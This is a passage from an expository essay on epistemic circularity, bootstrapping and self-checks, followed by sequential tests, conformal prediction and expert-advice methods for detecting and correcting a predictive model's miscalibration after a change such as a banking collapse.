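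An argument is epistemically circular if it supports the reliability of a source with premises that one believes only because of that source. The premises of the track-record argument are about goldfinches and trees and don't mention reliability, but she accepts them only because she relies on her eyesight. Anyone who seriously doubted her eyesight would doubt the premises too. This differs from what Alston calls logical circularity, where the conclusion is one of the premises, as in "my eyesight is reliable, therefore my eyesight is reliable". A logically circular argument can't establish anything.

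Alston calls a source basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability needs premises from the source itself. He thinks perception, memory and reasoning are plausibly basic. A loan model is not, because the bank's accounts record defaults whether or not the model predicted them. The lender can therefore check the model without relying on it by waiting for the outcomes. Until then, the lender has little to check it with except the model itself and its old data.

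### Gauges and red tables

The best-known example of epistemic circularity comes from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel, and Titelbaum retells it in *Tell Me You Love Me*. Roxanne's car has a reliable gas gauge, but she has no reason to believe that it is or isn't reliable. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she infers that the gauge was right. She does the same every day, never looking into the tank, and finally concludes from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

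Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Roxanne would have compiled the same perfect record with a broken gauge, so it seems obvious that she has learned nothing about whether hers works. She could have tested it by checking the fuel level with a dipstick.

Vogel intended the example as an objection to reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, and so is the gauge. If generalizing from many cases is reliable too, every step of her reasoning meets the reliabilist's standard, and so does her conclusion.

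Stewart Cohen showed that the problem is wider. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) describes Cohen's example of a father and son shopping for a red table. The son worries that the table is white, with red lights shining on it. The father replies that the table looks red, so it is red, and if it is red, it isn't a white table under red lights. His logic is valid, but he has done nothing to rule out the lights. Cohen calls this the problem of easy knowledge. It threatens any theory on which a source can give people knowledge before they know the source is reliable.

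Probability theory can explain what is wrong with the father's reply. Suppose that of 1,000 tables in such shops, 100 are red, 10 are white under red lights, and 890 don't look red. Then 110 tables look red. Seeing that a table looks red raises the chance that it is red from 10% to 91%, but also raises the chance that it is white under red lights from 1% to 9%. The father's evidence strongly supports his premise but counts against his conclusion. Wright (2012), in *Warrant Transmission and Entitlement*, calls it undeniable that evidence can have this double effect, but questions whether the effect explains what is wrong with such arguments in general.

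The lender would make the same mistake if he reasoned that his model still gives a typical applicant a 90% chance of repaying, so the chance is 90%, and so the collapse hasn't changed anything. The model would still give 90% if the applicants' behavior had changed and nothing else had.

### Tests that cannot fail

Titelbaum's explanation of Roxanne's error is that her test could not have gone against the gauge. He calls such a test a "no-lose investigation" and defines it by three conditions. Before the investigation:

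1. The person has no justification for believing the claim.
2. She knows that the investigation won't give her justification for believing that the claim is false.
3. She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would rule out such investigations, except in a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss. He imagines a king who has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumor is true, and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. The king will hear persuasive stories either way, so they can't give him a reason to believe the rumor, even if they are all true.

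Vogel had doubted this diagnosis because a person who checks whether she is conscious can't get the answer "no" either, but she surely knows that she is. Titelbaum replies that this case doesn't meet the first condition, because she already has justification for believing that she is conscious whenever she can ask.

The diagnosis fits Roxanne, but it doesn't cover every self-check. A lender who monitors his model's average confidence doesn't know in advance whether it will fall sharply and give him a reason to worry. Titelbaum's definition is also all-or-nothing. Suppose Roxanne's gauge had a one-in-a-million chance each day of showing an error message if it was broken. She could no longer be sure in advance that nothing would count against it, so her check would not be a no-lose investigation. But ten days without an error message would still be almost no evidence that the gauge worked.

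A more useful question is how much more likely a good result is if the source is sound than if it has a particular fault. In an example from *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett, 2013), Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer every one incorrectly, and fools answer at random. He asks an islander, "Are you a knight?" The islander says yes.

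Suppose Raymond initially thought the three types equally likely. Knights and knaves always say yes to this question, and fools say yes half the time. The islander's "yes" therefore raises the chance that he is a knight from 33% to 1/(1 + 1 + ½), or 40%. The question was a real test, since a "no" would have exposed a fool. If Raymond asks it nine more times and always hears "yes", he can practically rule out a fool. But he can't get the chance of a knight above 50%, because a knave would have given the same ten answers.

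He would do much better with ten questions whose answers he already knows, such as whether two plus two is four, because he can then check the islander's answers as one checks a forecaster's predictions against outcomes. If the islander gets them all right, he can't be a knave, and the chance that he is a knight is 99.9%.

Barnett argues instead, with some qualifications, that there is nothing especially wrong with asking a source about its own reliability. Raymond's mistake is to trust an islander he knows nothing about, and it would be equally wrong to trust the islander about the weather. Likewise, Roxanne had no right to believe on the first day that the tank was full. If Barnett is right, a lender who has no reason to think his model is still reliable after the crash makes a mistake as soon as he uses it to assess a loan, before he tries to check the model.

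### Consistency checks

Some self-checks can prove that a predictor is miscalibrated. Suppose a lender gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 20% chance of missing a payment and a 30% chance of both losing their job and missing a payment. The second outcome can't be more common than the first, because it includes missing a payment. If 25% of borrowers lost their job and missed a payment, and nobody else missed one, each forecast would be off by 5 percentage points. No other result would give a smaller total error, so the lender's expected calibration error is at least 0.05 in every possible environment.

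This doesn't contradict the argument that no self-check can be right in every environment, because that argument applies only if the predictor is calibrated in some environment. This lender's forecasts aren't calibrated in any environment, so a check that rejects them is always right.

Suppose he notices the error and changes the 30% to 15%. His forecasts are now consistent, and they would be calibrated if 20% of borrowers missed a payment and 15% also lost their jobs. But after a crash the true figures might be 60% and 50%, and his forecasts would still be consistent with each other. The two rain forecasters who were certain of 90% and 10% were also consistent, and at least one of them was badly wrong.

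Passing a consistency check still rules out some faults. For example, the chat models that were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own failed a simple check of this kind, and a model that passed it would not have that bias. But such checks are nearly useless for detecting a change in the environment, because a fixed model that was consistent before a crash will be equally consistent afterwards.

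### The skeptic

Ancient skeptics argued that the problem affects all knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* sets out a modern version, the problem of the criterion. Suppose a person can't know anything from a source until she knows the source is reliable, and can't know it is reliable until she knows that some of the beliefs she gets from it are true. She could check those beliefs with another source, but she would first have to know that the other source is reliable. Since she has a limited number of sources, she must eventually return to one she has already used.

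This argument is hard to dismiss because bad sources can pass the same tests as good ones. The philosopher Thomas Reid said that using reason to prove that reason is reliable is like asking a man whether he is honest. Alston admitted in a later book that a believer in crystal balls could also make a track-record argument, by checking each vision with another look into the ball.

A skeptic would advise the lender to suspend judgment about whether his borrowers will repay. This is reasonable advice about the model until some outcomes arrive. But a thorough skeptic would have given the same advice in ordinary times. She would also doubt the outcomes, since the lender relies on his eyesight and memory when he reads the accounts. Her argument therefore gives him no reason to trust the model less after a collapse than before it. He also can't use it to decide what to do about his loans, because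 refusing them all is also a decision.

### The reliabilist

Reliabilists reject the skeptic's first assumption. They hold that a reliable source can give people knowledge even if they have never considered whether it is reliable. A small child who sees a dog knows that there is a dog, although she has no opinion about her eyesight. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, accuses philosophers who deny this of over-intellectualizing knowledge.

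Alston defends this view by arguing that no one can ever meet the skeptic's requirement. Suppose that seeing a tree justifies a person in believing the tree is there only if she also has a justified belief that her eyesight is reliable. It would be arbitrary to stop there, so she should also need a justified belief that eyesight combined with that belief is reliable, and so on forever. At some point a source has to provide justification without a further justified belief that it is reliable, so it may as well do so at the start. If it does, the premises of the track-record argument can be justified before its conclusion and can then support it.

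Alston accepts that such an argument can't persuade anyone who doubts the source. He also accepts that nobody can justify all their beliefs by argument, because the attempt soon requires the claim about reliability that it was meant to prove. He thinks this limits what philosophers can hope to do, but not what people can know.

This is a strong reply to general skepticism, but it doesn't resolve Roxanne's case. She doesn't doubt her gauge, so the simple version of the view implies that she can learn that it is reliable by reading it repeatedly. Becker (2013), in *Why reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, replies that this objection depends on too crude a notion of reliability. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) instead places modest restrictions on this type of reasoning without banning it.

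The simple version offers little help to a lender who suspects a change. It implies that his forecasts are justified if his model is still reliable, which is what he wants to find out. Most reliabilists add that a good reason to doubt a source removes the justification for beliefs that come from it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Michael Bergmann with the further point that beliefs from the doubted source can't restore that justification. With these additions, the lender can still use his model on an ordinary day without first proving that it works, but after a banking collapse he needs evidence from outside the model.

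### The coherentist

Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, so no single belief has to be justified before the others. This view is most convincing when the beliefs come from independent sources. If five surveyors map a city separately and their maps agree, the best explanation is that the maps are accurate, even if nobody had reason to trust any one surveyor.

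Agreement among the surveyors is much weaker evidence of accuracy if they copied from each other. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, makes this point in *My Kind of Reflection*, on the site Read the Sequences. Five accurate maps of a city will be consistent, but so will one imaginary map and four copies of it.

Like the copied maps, Roxanne's beliefs about the tank, the readings and the gauge's reliability fit together because they all come from the same source, the gauge. Coherentism therefore seems to make knowledge as easy to get as reliabilism does, as the philosopher James Van Cleve has argued. Ernest Sosa tries to combine the two views. He distinguishes "animal" knowledge, which requires only a true belief from a reliable source, from "reflective" knowledge, which also requires a coherent view of why the source is reliable. But Roxanne could get that coherent view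 by the same steps as before.

A coherentist would tell the lender to look for beliefs that no longer fit together. If the news reports mass layoffs while his model still predicts that 90% of borrowers will repay, he should revise one of these beliefs or find an explanation that reconciles them. He should also consider where his evidence comes from. His model, his own experience and his colleague's spreadsheet may all support 90%, but if all three are based on the old economy, their agreement is weak evidence about the new one. He might learn more by phoning twenty borrowers.

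### Yudkowsky's view

Yudkowsky agrees with the skeptic that justification eventually runs in a loop, but not that people should stop trying to justify their beliefs. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, he treats whether to trust his own brain as an ordinary question, and considers how well his brain works in practice and how natural selection produced it. He has to judge the answers with that same brain, but he sees no alternative, since he would use his brain even to decide to trust a computer program instead. Refusing to use his best reasoning would only mean using something worse.

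A reasoner's approval of its own methods proves little about whether they are reliable. In one thought experiment, creatures believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but by their own standards this is an excellent reason to keep the method, because repeated failure makes them expect it to succeed next time.

Yudkowsky separates good loops from bad ones by asking for a causal explanation of how a belief could have come to match the world. Suppose a sheet of paper contains two sentences, "Everything on this sheet is true" and "A helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". The sentences support each other, but nothing connects the paper to any helium. He argues that human reasoning does have such an explanation, because natural selection would have eliminated brains that were hopeless at learning from experience.

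The imaginary creatures would reject this explanation because it depends on the kind of reasoning they distrust. Yudkowsky accepts that no argument could persuade every possible mind, and he admits that he has not formally defined the difference between his loops and circular logic. He allows the loops partly for a practical reason. He developed these views while thinking about how an AI could rewrite its own code, and such an AI would have to use its current reasoning to decide whether a change to that reasoning was an improvement.

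Yudkowsky's approach lets the lender adjust his forecast before any outcomes arrive. Yudkowsky expects the future to resemble the past "on the most stable level of organization I can identify". The link between job loss and missed repayments is probably more stable than the overall repayment rate. Suppose 95% of borrowers with jobs repay, and 45% of those without jobs do. If 10% of borrowers used to be out of work, then 90% repaid overall. If the lender expects the collapse to raise the share out of work to 30%, his forecast should fall to 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 45% = 80%.

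This forecast makes better use of what he knows, but it still depends on the 95% and the 45% being correct after the collapse. If people with jobs have also started to default because their wages have fallen, he may not find out until they miss their payments, however carefully he examines his reasons for trusting those figures.

### Gödel's and Löb's theorems

The limits on self-checks may seem to follow from results in logic about what formal systems can prove about themselves. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to systems that include a certain amount of arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. If such a system is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

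Martin Löb proved a related theorem in 1955. If a system of this kind can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for some statement S, it can also prove S. A consistent system therefore can't prove that everything it proves is true. If it could, it could prove "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", so it could also prove that 0 = 1, which would make it inconsistent.

Using a system to prove its own consistency is similar to using Roxanne's gauge to check itself. An inconsistent system can prove every statement, including its own consistency, so such a proof would not reassure anyone who doubted that the system was consistent.

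But the argument about calibration doesn't depend on either theorem. It applies even to the spam filter, which can't prove anything. The filter lacks evidence that reading some of the new emails would supply, whereas no amount of data would let a consistent system escape Gödel's theorem. Even a machine that knew every truth of arithmetic, including its own consistency, would still not know what spammers had recently sent.

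## Detecting and correcting miscalibration as outcomes arrive

Reading some recent emails is the quickest way to find out what spammers have been sending. The filter gives every email without a link a 20% chance of being spam. If spammers have removed their links, the true chance is 43%, and reading about 34 of these emails is usually enough to favor 43% over 20% by 100 to 1. The argument against self-checks no longer applies once outcomes are known, because outcomes can differ between environments whose inputs look identical.

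### Betting against the predictor

Suppose a predictor gives each of its answers a 90% chance of being right, and a critic suspects the true chance is 60%. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, treat testing such a claim as making a series of bets. The critic starts with $1 and stakes all his money each time. A wrong answer multiplies it by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a right one by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3. These odds are fair if the predictor's 90% is correct, because the critic's money then stays the same on average (0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1).

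The critic's money always equals the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far if he is right, divided by their probability if the predictor is right. If he is right, the natural logarithm of his money grows by an average of 0.6 × ln(2/3) + 0.4 × ln 4 = 0.31 per answer, and no other way of betting makes it grow faster. To reach $100 he needs a total of ln 100 = 4.6, which takes about 15 answers. The same calculation gives very different figures for other predictors:

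| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Average gain per answer | Answers needed for 100 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 0.31 | 15 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.044 | 104 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 0.014 | 330 |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.00039 | 12,000 |

These figures assume that the critic correctly guesses the predictor's accuracy. If he bets on 60% and the accuracy is actually 80%, he will almost certainly lose nearly all his money in the long run, even though the predictor is overconfident. He can protect himself by putting 50 cents on each possibility. One of the two stakes then has to grow 200-fold instead of 100-fold, which takes 17 answers instead of 15 if the accuracy is 60%, and 119 instead of 104 if it is 80%.

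The critic can check his money after every answer and stop whenever he likes. Ordinary statistical tests don't allow this, because they assume a sample size chosen in advance. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that testing a stable model every day, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, will almost certainly produce one within a year.

Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, limits the critic's false alarms. If the predictor's probabilities are correct, the chance that the critic ever turns his $1 into $100 is at most 1%, however long he keeps betting. To see why, suppose he stops as soon as he has $100. Fair bets can't raise his expected money above $1, whatever his rule for stopping. But if he reached $100 more than 1% of the time, his expected money would be more than $1.

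The bets are fair only if each stated probability is correct given all the earlier outcomes. The forecaster who gave every company a 5% chance of failing had the right probability for each company, but 70% of them fail together in a downturn. In every downturn, a critic who multiplied the results for 100 companies in the same year would wrongly conclude that she was miscalibrated, so his chance of a false alarm in a single year would be about 4%. He should treat the year as one observation, or let her revise her forecast after each failure.

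### When the date of the change is unknown

The critic has a harder task if the predictor starts out calibrated and becomes miscalibrated later. While it is calibrated, the logarithm of his money falls by an average of 0.23 per answer, so after 1,000 answers he typically has about 10⁻⁹⁸ dollars. If accuracy then drops to 60%, he needs about 727 answers to get back to $1 and another 15 to reach $100. This delay grows with the length of the calibrated period.

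The usual solution is to restart the test. The CUSUM ("cumulative sum") method, which dates from 1954, tops the critic's money back up to $1 whenever it falls below that. Because he never runs out of money, he will eventually raise a false alarm, so the guarantee is about how long this takes. According to *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021), a critic who raises the alarm when his money reaches $10,000 will go at least 10,000 answers on average before a false alarm. He would detect the drop to 60% after about 30 answers.

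A user can limit the chance of ever getting a false alarm by dividing the original $1 among many critics, each starting at a different answer. Farran gives the critic who starts at answer k a stake of 1/(k(k + 1)) dollars. These stakes add up to $1, so Ville's inequality applies to the critics' combined money. The critic who starts at answer 1,001 has about a millionth of a dollar and can turn it into $100 in about 59 answers.

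| Test | Limit on false alarms | Answers needed after a change at 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One critic from the start | 1% chance of ever having one | 742 |
| A new critic for every answer | 1% chance of ever having one | 59 |
| CUSUM, alarm at $10,000 | One per 10,000 answers or more, on average | 30 |

*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) proves that restarting helps in the same way when the distributions before and after the change are both unknown. The detection delay can otherwise grow in proportion to the time before the change, but restarting limits this growth to the logarithm of that time. For late changes, no method can do much better. In one of the paper's simulations, restarting detected the latest changes about 350 times faster.

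### How well the tests work

*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) presents a CUSUM test that needs only a model's stated probabilities and the outcomes. The test was set to give a false alarm about once every 200 steps. In simulations, it took 205 to 234 steps on average to give a false alarm when the forecasts were calibrated, and 14 to 43 steps to detect various kinds of miscalibration. In one case, the true odds of every event were half the stated odds, so events forecast at 90% had an 82% chance of happening. The test detected this after 38 steps with one outcome per step, and after 19 steps with three.

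A user can respond to an alarm by recalibrating the model on recent outcomes. Franck and colleagues think it is probably better to ask people who know the subject what has changed, such as whether the images now include new kinds of object.

Vovk and colleagues use a test that doesn't need stated probabilities. It ranks the model's error on each new case among all its errors so far. If the cases are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely. A critic can bet against this by betting that some ranks will come up more often than others, and the record of the critic's money is called a conformal test martingale. The researchers trained models to predict the quality ratings of white wines, then switched to red ones. With one type of model and a CUSUM rule, the median alarm came after 68 red wines. When the test used only the size of the errors and not their direction, the median rose to 221.

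With the same CUSUM rule, the fastest test raised an alarm after only 29 red wines. It used no ratings and measured how far each wine was from the nearest one in the training data. It is therefore a self-check, and it would have raised the same alarm if the model had predicted the red wines' ratings perfectly.

Rank-based tests also have a limited time to detect a change. After several hundred red wines, a new red wine no longer looks unusual among all the wines so far, and in some of the experiments the evidence stopped growing. A critic who bets against the stated probabilities doesn't have this problem, because he keeps winning for as long as the predictor stays overconfident.

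Farran's method looks for changes in calibration by calculating where each outcome fell in the range the model had forecast and testing whether the pattern of these positions changes. In 10,000 simulated data streams, it gave a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in the rest. Detection took an average of 77 outcomes when the change was abrupt and affected everything, and 1,919 when the change at first affected only some inputs. ADWIN, an older method, took 27 and 115 outcomes respectively and had fewer false alarms, but it has no guarantee for indefinite monitoring. Four other standard methods, at their default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams.

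Farran's method tests for change, so it will not flag a model that was badly calibrated from the start and stays that way, except by chance. It may also raise an alarm when a model's calibration improves.

### Late and missing outcomes

These tests measure delay by the number of outcomes, and a lender may wait months for the first 15. Late outcomes also make each bet less informative. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) explains that a critic can't just multiply the results of his bets when forecasts look several steps ahead. Forecasts made in January and February for inflation a year later share eleven months, so one shock in the summer can make both wrong. The critic can instead test the January forecasts of successive years as one series, the February forecasts as another, and so on, and then average the evidence. For forecasts twelve months ahead,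 one version of the test also requires e × ln 12, or about 6.8, times as much evidence to allow for stopping at any time.

Some outcomes are never observed. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants he refused would have repaid, so if his model has become too pessimistic about them, testing it on approved loans won't reveal the error.

After a crash, the lender may also want to know how his model is failing. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) presents a test that takes the number of defaults each month as given and examines which loans defaulted. If the crash has raised every borrower's odds of default by the same factor, this test can't detect the change, and he would need a separate test for the overall level of defaults. He can then correct the model by multiplying all its odds by that factor. If the first test raises an alarm, the model's distinctions between safe and risky borrowers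 no longer match the outcomes, and a single correction won't be enough.

### What an audit costs

An auditor can also collect a batch of new outcomes and estimate the calibration error directly. Wang's impossibility theorem covers estimates made without outcomes. Wang also shows that if a predictor's error rate is e, an auditor can't reliably detect a calibration gap as large as e with far fewer than 1/e outcomes.

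Better predictors are harder to audit because their errors are rarer. Suppose a predictor assigns 99.9% confidence to its predictions but is right 99.8% of the time, so it makes twice as many errors as it should. It has an 82% chance of making no errors in 100 cases, and a calibrated predictor has a 90% chance, so a clean record hardly distinguishes them. With 1,000 cases, an auditor who rejects any predictor with two or more errors would catch the overconfident one 59% of the time but would also reject the calibrated one 26% of the time. Telling them apart with 100-to-1 evidence takes about 12,000 cases, as the earlier table shows.

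Overall calibration error is harder to estimate than accuracy. It is an average of absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so chance differences add to it instead of canceling. Wang finds that with randomly chosen cases, the uncertainty of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of outcomes, so reducing it tenfold takes about 1,000 times as many outcomes. For a model that gets 16% of MMLU's 14,042 questions wrong, Wang puts the smallest detectable difference in calibration error at about 0.028, compared with 0.006 for accuracy.

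An auditor who can choose which cases to check does better. She first checks a few cases at each level of confidence to find where the predictor is overconfident and where it is underconfident. She then focuses on the levels where the direction is clear, since errors in both directions can cancel there. With this strategy, a tenfold reduction takes only about 100 times as many outcomes. In Wang's tests on three language models, estimates based on 2,000 chosen questions were off by less than 0.01. This works for photographs that an expert can label on request, but a lender can't order a borrower to default or repay early.

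Audits also go out of date. If the calibration error could grow by half a percentage point a month and a hospital can tolerate 2 points, an audit stays valid for four months under Wang's formula. The formula assumes gradual change, so an abrupt change can invalidate an audit the next day.

Han and colleagues showed that unlabelled inputs can't guarantee useful prediction sets for every type of outcome, and calculated how many labelled outcomes would be enough. Suppose a user wants 90% coverage for each of 60 classes, with 95% confidence that all 60 reach it. The researchers' method scores how badly each class fits an input and leaves out classes that score above a threshold, which it sets for each class using labelled examples of that class. If a class has m examples, there is a 0.9ᵐ chance that none of them comes from the worst-fitting 10% of that class, in which case even the highest score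 seen would be too low a threshold. Making this chance small enough for 60 classes at once takes 74 examples of each, or 4,440 in total. Until a class has 74, every prediction set must include it.

This takes many more cases when a class is rare. If a class makes up one case in 1,000, finding 74 examples takes about 74,000 randomly chosen cases.

Han and colleagues tested this on a model that recognizes 60 human actions, using people who were not in the training data. With 79 examples per class, the guaranteed sets were 4.4 times as large as those of a simpler method with no joint guarantee, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. With the simpler method, thresholds based on the new outcomes did worse than the old thresholds for the tenth of classes with the lowest coverage until there were about 42 new examples of each class. Replacing old data with a few new outcomes can therefore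 be worse than keeping the old data, even after a real change.

### Adjusting prediction sets after every outcome

A predictor can also correct itself without first deciding whether the environment has changed. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction sets. The user chooses a target miss rate α, such as 10%. The method keeps a working miss rate a, which determines how large the next set will be. A lower a gives a larger set. After each outcome, the method updates a by this rule:

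a(t+1) = a(t) + g × (α − err(t))

Here err(t) is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and g is the step size. With α = 0.1 and g = 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.045 and each success raises it by 0.005, so one miss offsets nine successes.

The method's guarantee follows from simple arithmetic. If a falls below 0, the next set contains every possible answer, so it can't miss, and a rises again. If a goes above 1, the next set is empty, so it must miss, and a falls. Therefore a always stays between −g and 1 + g. Adding up all the updates over T rounds gives:

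a(T+1) − a(1) = g × (αT − number of misses)

The left side can't be larger than max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g in either direction. Dividing by gT gives a limit on how far the observed miss rate can be from its target:

|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(a(1), 1 − a(1)) + g) / (gT)

If a starts at 0.1 and g is 0.05, then over 1,000 rounds the limit is 0.95/50 = 0.019, so the sets will contain the true answer between 88.1% and 91.9% of the time. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent, because the derivation doesn't use probabilities.

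The step size determines how quickly the method reacts. Suppose that after a crash, every prediction set misses unless it includes all possible outcomes. With g = 0.05, the method starts including all outcomes after three misses. With g = 0.005, the value Gibbs and Candès used in their experiments, it takes 23. But a large step makes the sets swing between too small and too large even when nothing has changed. A small step also weakens the guarantee, since with g = 0.005 the limit for 1,000 rounds is 0.18, which is too loose to be of much use.

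Gibbs and Candès used the method to predict how much stock prices would fluctuate. During the 2008 financial crisis, sets with a fixed value of a often failed to contain the true figure for the mortgage company Fannie Mae. The adaptive sets' coverage, averaged over two-year periods, stayed close to 90% for Fannie Mae and the 11 other stocks they examined. Coverage can still be poor for a few weeks at the start of a crisis without changing a two-year average much.

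### Sets that cover without informing

A forecaster who knows nothing can achieve the same coverage. If she gives a set of every possible answer on 90% of days and an empty set on the other 10%, her coverage is exactly 90%, but her sets provide no information about the answer. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the adaptive guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the whole stream.

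*The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (Liu, 2026) studies a stricter requirement, under which the number of misses must never exceed its quota. For example, a factory may be able to correct one missed fault for every ten parts it inspects, and can't use next week's repair capacity early. At a target miss rate of 10%, the first nine prediction sets must all contain the correct answer, since one miss would exceed the quota. After that, the method can meet this requirement in any environment by including every possible answer whenever the quota runs out.

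Even a predictor that knows the exact probabilities needs larger sets to meet this guarantee. If each of its sets has exactly a 10% chance of missing, it will have more than 100 misses in 1,000 almost half the time. Liu proves that in a stable environment, the smallest possible total extra size grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets if the user measures it at one date known in advance. If the expected extra size has to stay low at every date, the smallest possible total grows with the cube root of the number of sets. In both cases, the average extra size per set shrinks towards zero.

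This stricter rule doesn't exclude the uninformative forecaster either. She never exceeds her quota if she keeps repeating a cycle of giving every possible answer for nine days and none on the tenth. To exclude her, a guarantee must also limit the size of the sets. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) therefore aims for sets whose average size is close to that of the best fixed interval chosen with hindsight. This comparison is useful if one interval would have worked throughout, but after an abrupt change the best fixed interval may be very wide.

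### Learning from expert advice

The field of prediction with expert advice centers on comparing a method with the best alternative in hindsight. The "experts" can be people, models or simple rules. After every round, the forecaster learns each expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1 such as the squared error of a probability. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the lowest total loss of any expert.

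In the standard method, each expert starts with a weight of 1, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average of the experts' predictions. After each round, she multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate, so experts who do badly lose influence.

Her regret stays small because her own losses are tied to the total weight. Suppose there are N experts and T rounds. If the best expert's total loss is L*, that expert ends with a weight of e^(−ηL*), so the total weight is at least this much. For losses like squared error, a round in which the forecaster loses ℓ multiplies the total weight by at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8). If her own total loss is L, the final weight is therefore at most N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Combining the two limits gives:

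L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The best choice of η makes the right side equal to √(T ln N / 2). With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, that is about 107, or 0.011 per round. With 1,000 experts, the limit would rise only to 186. Like the guarantee for adaptive prediction sets, this one holds for every possible sequence.

The guarantee is weaker when outcomes arrive late. If they arrive 30 rounds late, the forecaster can run 30 copies of the method in rotation, so that each copy receives its last outcome before its next turn. Each copy then uses only a thirtieth of the outcomes, which raises the limit for 10 experts from 107 to about 590.

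The basic method can also be slow to shift weight away from an expert that used to be good. Suppose one expert loses an average of 0.1 per round and another 0.3, and after 5,000 rounds they swap. The second expert will need about another 5,000 rounds to regain an equal weight. The critic's losses before a change cause the same problem. In 1998, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proposed a solution called fixed share. After each round, the method takes a small share of every expert's weight and divides the total equally among all of them, which keeps any expert's weight from becoming too small to recover. The share plays a similar role to the hazard rate in a change-point model.

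With fixed share, the forecaster can compete with a plan that switches experts at the best possible moments. Over 10,000 rounds with 10 experts, there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ plans with exactly three switches. If she treated each plan as an expert, the formula would limit her regret to about 417. Fixed share limits it to about 430 if she sets the share well, and she needs to store only ten weights.

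Methods for combining expert advice can also help choose the step size for adaptive prediction sets. A user can run several copies of the procedure with different step sizes and give more weight to those that have recently done well. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès's follow-up to their first paper, draws on these methods.

Low regret doesn't imply good calibration. Suppose all ten experts give a 90% chance of repayment after a crash, when the true chance is 50%. The forecaster will also say 90%, and her regret will be zero. Her average squared error will be 0.41, compared with 0.25 if she had said 50%. She could have avoided this by including experts who always say 50%, 60% and so on, or one who follows the repayment rate of the last hundred loans. These are easy to add, but she has to think of them, and they help only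 after some outcomes have arrived.

### Meta-induction

The philosopher Gerhard Schurz uses these results to answer Hume's problem of induction, most fully in *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019). His argument builds on Hans Reichenbach's suggestion in the 1930s that people could justify induction by showing that it will succeed if any method does.

Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. A "meta-inductivist" keeps a record of how well each available method has predicted, and gives more weight to the ones that have done better. The argument then has two steps:

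1. In every possible world, including one where nature keeps changing, the meta-inductivist will in the long run predict at least almost as well as the best available method. This is a mathematical theorem, so it doesn't assume that nature is uniform.
2. So far, ordinary induction has predicted much better than its rivals. The meta-inductivist should therefore rely on it now.

If a fortune-teller began to predict better than scientists, the meta-inductivist would start to follow the fortune-teller. The meta-inductivist's policy doesn't depend on induction being the best method, so it avoids the circle Hume described. The policy doesn't support a believer in crystal balls who checks each vision by looking into the ball again, because the meta-inductivist compares the visions with what happened.

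This argument is impressive because it gives a reason to learn from experience that doesn't rely on experience having worked. But it justifies much less than most people want from induction, because the theorem doesn't imply that any method will predict well. If the world were a series of fair coin tosses, the meta-inductivist would do no better than chance, like everyone else.

The theorem also covers only the methods she can observe. Tom Sterkenburg has argued that this is a serious problem, because people keep inventing new methods, and a guarantee for a fixed list doesn't automatically extend to a growing one. He otherwise thinks Schurz comes close to a real justification, but only for using induction for now, since the advice changes if the methods' track records change.

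Meta-induction's guarantee is also weakest just after an abrupt change. After a banking collapse, every model a lender can consult is weighted by its record in the old economy. A lender using meta-induction keeps following the models with the best records until new outcomes arrive, and all of them could be wrong about the next thousand loans without contradicting the theorem.

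## Acting when calibration is in doubt

After a banking collapse, a lender can limit the damage in several ways before he sees any outcomes. Each relies on some assumption about the change and leaves him worse off if nothing has changed.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

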